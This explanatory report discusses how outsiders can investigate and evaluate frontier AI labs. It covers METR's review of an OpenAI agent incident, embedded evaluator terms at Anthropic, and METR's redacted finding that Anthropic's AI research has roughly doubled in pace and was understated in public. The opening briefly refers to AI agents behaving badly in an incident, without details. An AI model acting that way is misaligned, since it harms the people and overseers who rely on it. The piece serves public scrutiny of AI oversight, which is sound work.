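On 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting the investigations or at least reviewing them. Six of the seven questions at OpenAI resembled ones in the proposal. The agreement left out three others, which METR had no power to insist on: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it.

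Air accident investigators do have such power. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. It sets its own questions and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce records or testify. A month later, it reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. In March, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had not named the 25 members of the factory team that worked on the doors. Boeing then supplied the names.

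The NTSB relies on manufacturers' expertise, so Boeing took part in the investigation, but the agency wrote the report. When Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists without permission that June, the NTSB cut off the company's access to its findings. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could disclose. The NTSB can also investigate the next accident without Boeing's goodwill.

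A subpoena cannot produce records that do not exist, and Boeing could find no paperwork on the removal of the panel and had recorded over the security video. At OpenAI, it is unclear whether some of the early evidence survives. The company told the reviewers that switching to a fresh copy of the software on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages, but it wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage the day before. Both could be true if the new copy started empty and the old files still exist. An investigator with a subpoena could demand those files, along with the training records and the staff's messages about the June alert.

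Companies might be less candid with an investigator they cannot refuse. Aviation law reduces this problem by barring the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It also protects trade secrets, but lets the agency publish them when public safety requires it, after notifying the company. An investigator of AI incidents could work under similar rules, so OpenAI does not need the final say over a report to protect its legitimate interest in hiding its training methods from competitors.

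No official inquiry appears to have published evidence it obtained from OpenAI about the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September. Senators can learn from METR what its reviewers saw, but they would have to get the rest of the evidence from OpenAI.

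## METR inside Anthropic: published conclusions and redacted evidence

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, so outsiders who want to see a frontier lab's records usually need the lab's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Dario Amodei wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In November METR published a study of Anthropic based on what it called unprecedented access to internal data. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

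### What the companies asked for in private

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the negotiations to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

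Both precautions would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. An engineer might not mention a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. An evaluator who has seen only one company's records can't easily tell whether a weak safeguard there is unusual.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had seen a contract that could stop evaluators from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an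 embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a company could use such a clause to remove most of a report's substance without claiming editorial control.

Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed later that month, included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not say how anyone should conduct it. A company could therefore comply with the accord while requiring its evaluators to get approval for everything they published.

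### Three tiers of access

On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three tiers, which Reuters described.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Must approve publication |
| Second | More information | Can redact, but the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Similar to the second tier |

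Six METR employees received company hardware and office space, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and kept only the right to make narrowly defined redactions. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms are much better for METR than the strict editorial control Anthropic reportedly still wanted ten days earlier.

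SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, got a much weaker deal. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had just admitted missing a gap in its filters on that subject for eleven months. Readers have more reason to want an independent opinion there than almost anywhere else, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason not to be too harsh, though it may also be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner.

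METR had worked under different terms earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their reasoning and examine non-public evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know how likely AI agents inside these companies were to cause harm deliberately. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

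The companies had broad power to redact in May and seem to have used it lightly, while Anthropic used a similarly broad power heavily in November. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about how agents misbehave is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how a company trains its models faster. Readers therefore can't predict from a contract's terms alone how much evidence will be left unredacted.

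### Who gets invited

Under Merton's universalism, any competent critic could join the argument. Anthropic's evaluators must have suitable expertise and be independent of the company, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These criteria are impersonal, but Anthropic decides who meets them, and it may still not admit a critic who meets them all.

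Anthropic can't admit every evaluator who applies, and it has good reasons to prefer METR, which knows its models and has kept its secrets before. METR has also repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, so it is not an uncritical reviewer. Still, one invited group's agreement doesn't show that the field agrees. Anthropic could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing how many qualified evaluators had asked for access, how many it had refused, and why.

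It is also unclear how strictly Anthropic applies the independence rule. Its first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture had partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but their parent company earns money when customers trust the model they are evaluating.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and METR's six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with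 the documents. They are also there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement of the three tiers. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Because the study did not come out of the embedded programme, neither the redactions nor METR's freedom to state its conclusions shows whether Anthropic has kept its promises about embedded evaluators.

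METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

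Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring the acceleration. The two researchers collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the records so quickly without their help, but it also depended on them for much of the evidence it saw.

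### Has progress doubled?

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index built by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index solves a practical problem, which is that no single test is easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones. Epoch assumes that a model's score s on a test depends on the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

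Here *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate every model's *C* and every test's *D* together, which puts old and new models on one scale. METR then compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on that scale before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to earlier pace |
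|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only random error within one method. With other choices, METR got results as low as 1.1, or hardly any acceleration. METR judged overall that the pace for well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

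METR offered two explanations for why the ratio drops to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The index might have understated Anthropic's early progress, or Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than other companies do. Understating early progress would inflate the ratio by making the earlier rate look too low. Suppose measured scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards. If the real earlier rate was 13, the ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR also warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress on vaguer work might be slower.

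Outsiders couldn't have produced the estimate of 1.9, because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic told METR the models' codenames (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) and finished training them between July and October. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders can test them and check part of METR's estimate, though by then the company will probably have better models.

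METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although they still disagreed among themselves. This counts in METR's favour, because people who reach a conclusion they did not expect are less likely to have read their own opinions into the data. But readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded the staff.

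### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom did research entirely alone, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more.

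Anthropic's employees reported far more dramatic gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. METR's 2025 experiment with programmers had also shown that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster.

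Even if the 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with a mere doubling. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the company's research time twelvefold and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

With p at 55 per cent, the result is about 2. The remaining 45 per cent might include waiting for training runs to finish or deciding which experiments should get scarce chips. Once AI has made the rest of the work almost instantaneous, these steps limit the overall speed, and a better assistant adds little unless it shortens them too.

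METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that there were no clear bottlenecks. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers who want to know whether the acceleration will continue have to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

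### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

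METR admitted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. This ambiguity makes the redactions a more serious problem. One honest and competent reader would be nearly enough if the evidence were clear, but experts could reasonably interpret it in different ways, so the conclusion depends heavily on who read it.

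McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the arguments.

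The second reason is stronger than most safety arguments for secrecy. OpenAI never explained how knowing GPT-4's size would help anyone do harm, but a good method for automating AI research could plainly help a careless company move faster. Still, McCandlish's two reasons apply to rival developers and publications they can read, so they don't justify withholding the evidence from a government or from a second evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

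In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objected that the public had received the conclusions without the evidence. Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing it. He wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

The study also came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. News that the company was improving its models twice as fast might please investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. METR's comparison of two versions of an earlier report shows more about how the company handles such news.

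### The private report and the warning threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup just below twofold, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

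The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined a figure well short of two, and would not have known that the company itself thought the figure might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This may be METR's most useful finding, because nobody could have detected the understatement from the published report. METR could disclose it without revealing any method that a competitor might copy.

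The comparison appeared in a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company crosses it before the danger is high. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

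Anthropic's own figures from September look lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The company also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, but this is a share of the work and does not directly measure speed.

Even the figures for speed may not measure the same thing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the past year with earlier years. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Other causes alone would then have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level. If AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, progress is now 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. If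 AI had already made the earlier research 20 per cent faster, the figure is about 1.9. Progress can therefore have doubled without AI having doubled the speed of research, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether a threshold of two has been reached because they chose different comparisons.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be much easier to judge if the company stated which comparison its threshold uses and gave its full range of estimates, including the possibility that it has already crossed the threshold.

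### How outsiders could check more

The third tier improves on the terms of the November study by letting METR say publicly when it thinks Anthropic has redacted something for a bad reason. But readers still can't see the redacted text, so they have to decide whom to believe. In American freedom-of-information cases, a judge can read a withheld document privately and decide whether the government must release it. Anthropic and METR could agree in advance on someone to settle their disputes the same way. They could also set a date for releasing the redacted evidence, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years.

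It is uncertain how much the third tier would have changed in November. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what can be redacted. Evidence about what is speeding up research doesn't clearly fit any of these. Either Anthropic would have had to let METR publish much more of that evidence, or the categories it can redact are wider than the examples suggest. The embedded team's first report on the same subject would show which of these is true.

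A second review team with equal access would help most where the evidence is ambiguous. It could study the same records without knowing METR's answer, much as Los Alamos and Livermore assess the same weapon with different codes. METR and the second team could then each publish an estimate without revealing any secrets. If one estimated 1.9 and the other 1.3, readers would learn how much the result depends on judgement. The second team should include people whom METR would not have hired, since reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes. METR could do this on a smaller scale immediately by publishing the separate estimates of its own staff, who disagreed.

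Money is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations, than for commercial evaluators, which need clients. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who picks and pays the evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

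The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Rechecking was possible because someone could go back and measure the same chimney. AI companies could copy the fund and the lottery fairly easily by paying into a common pool that randomly assigned qualified evaluators to them. Rechecking an AI evaluation would require a second person with access to the records.

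Companies are unlikely to accept all this voluntarily, but a law could require it. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, according to thezvi. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall safety record. If Congress replaced state rules without requiring audits, evaluators would still need the companies' consent.

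Requiring labs to hire an auditor would not solve much by itself either. A lab could legally choose a friendly firm, show it a narrow set of records and keep the report confidential. Legislators would have to decide who appoints the auditor, which records the company must hand over, and who rules on redactions. They would also need to let the auditor publish its conclusions and say when a company's public account is more reassuring than its private one. METR was able to do this in November because Anthropic allowed it.
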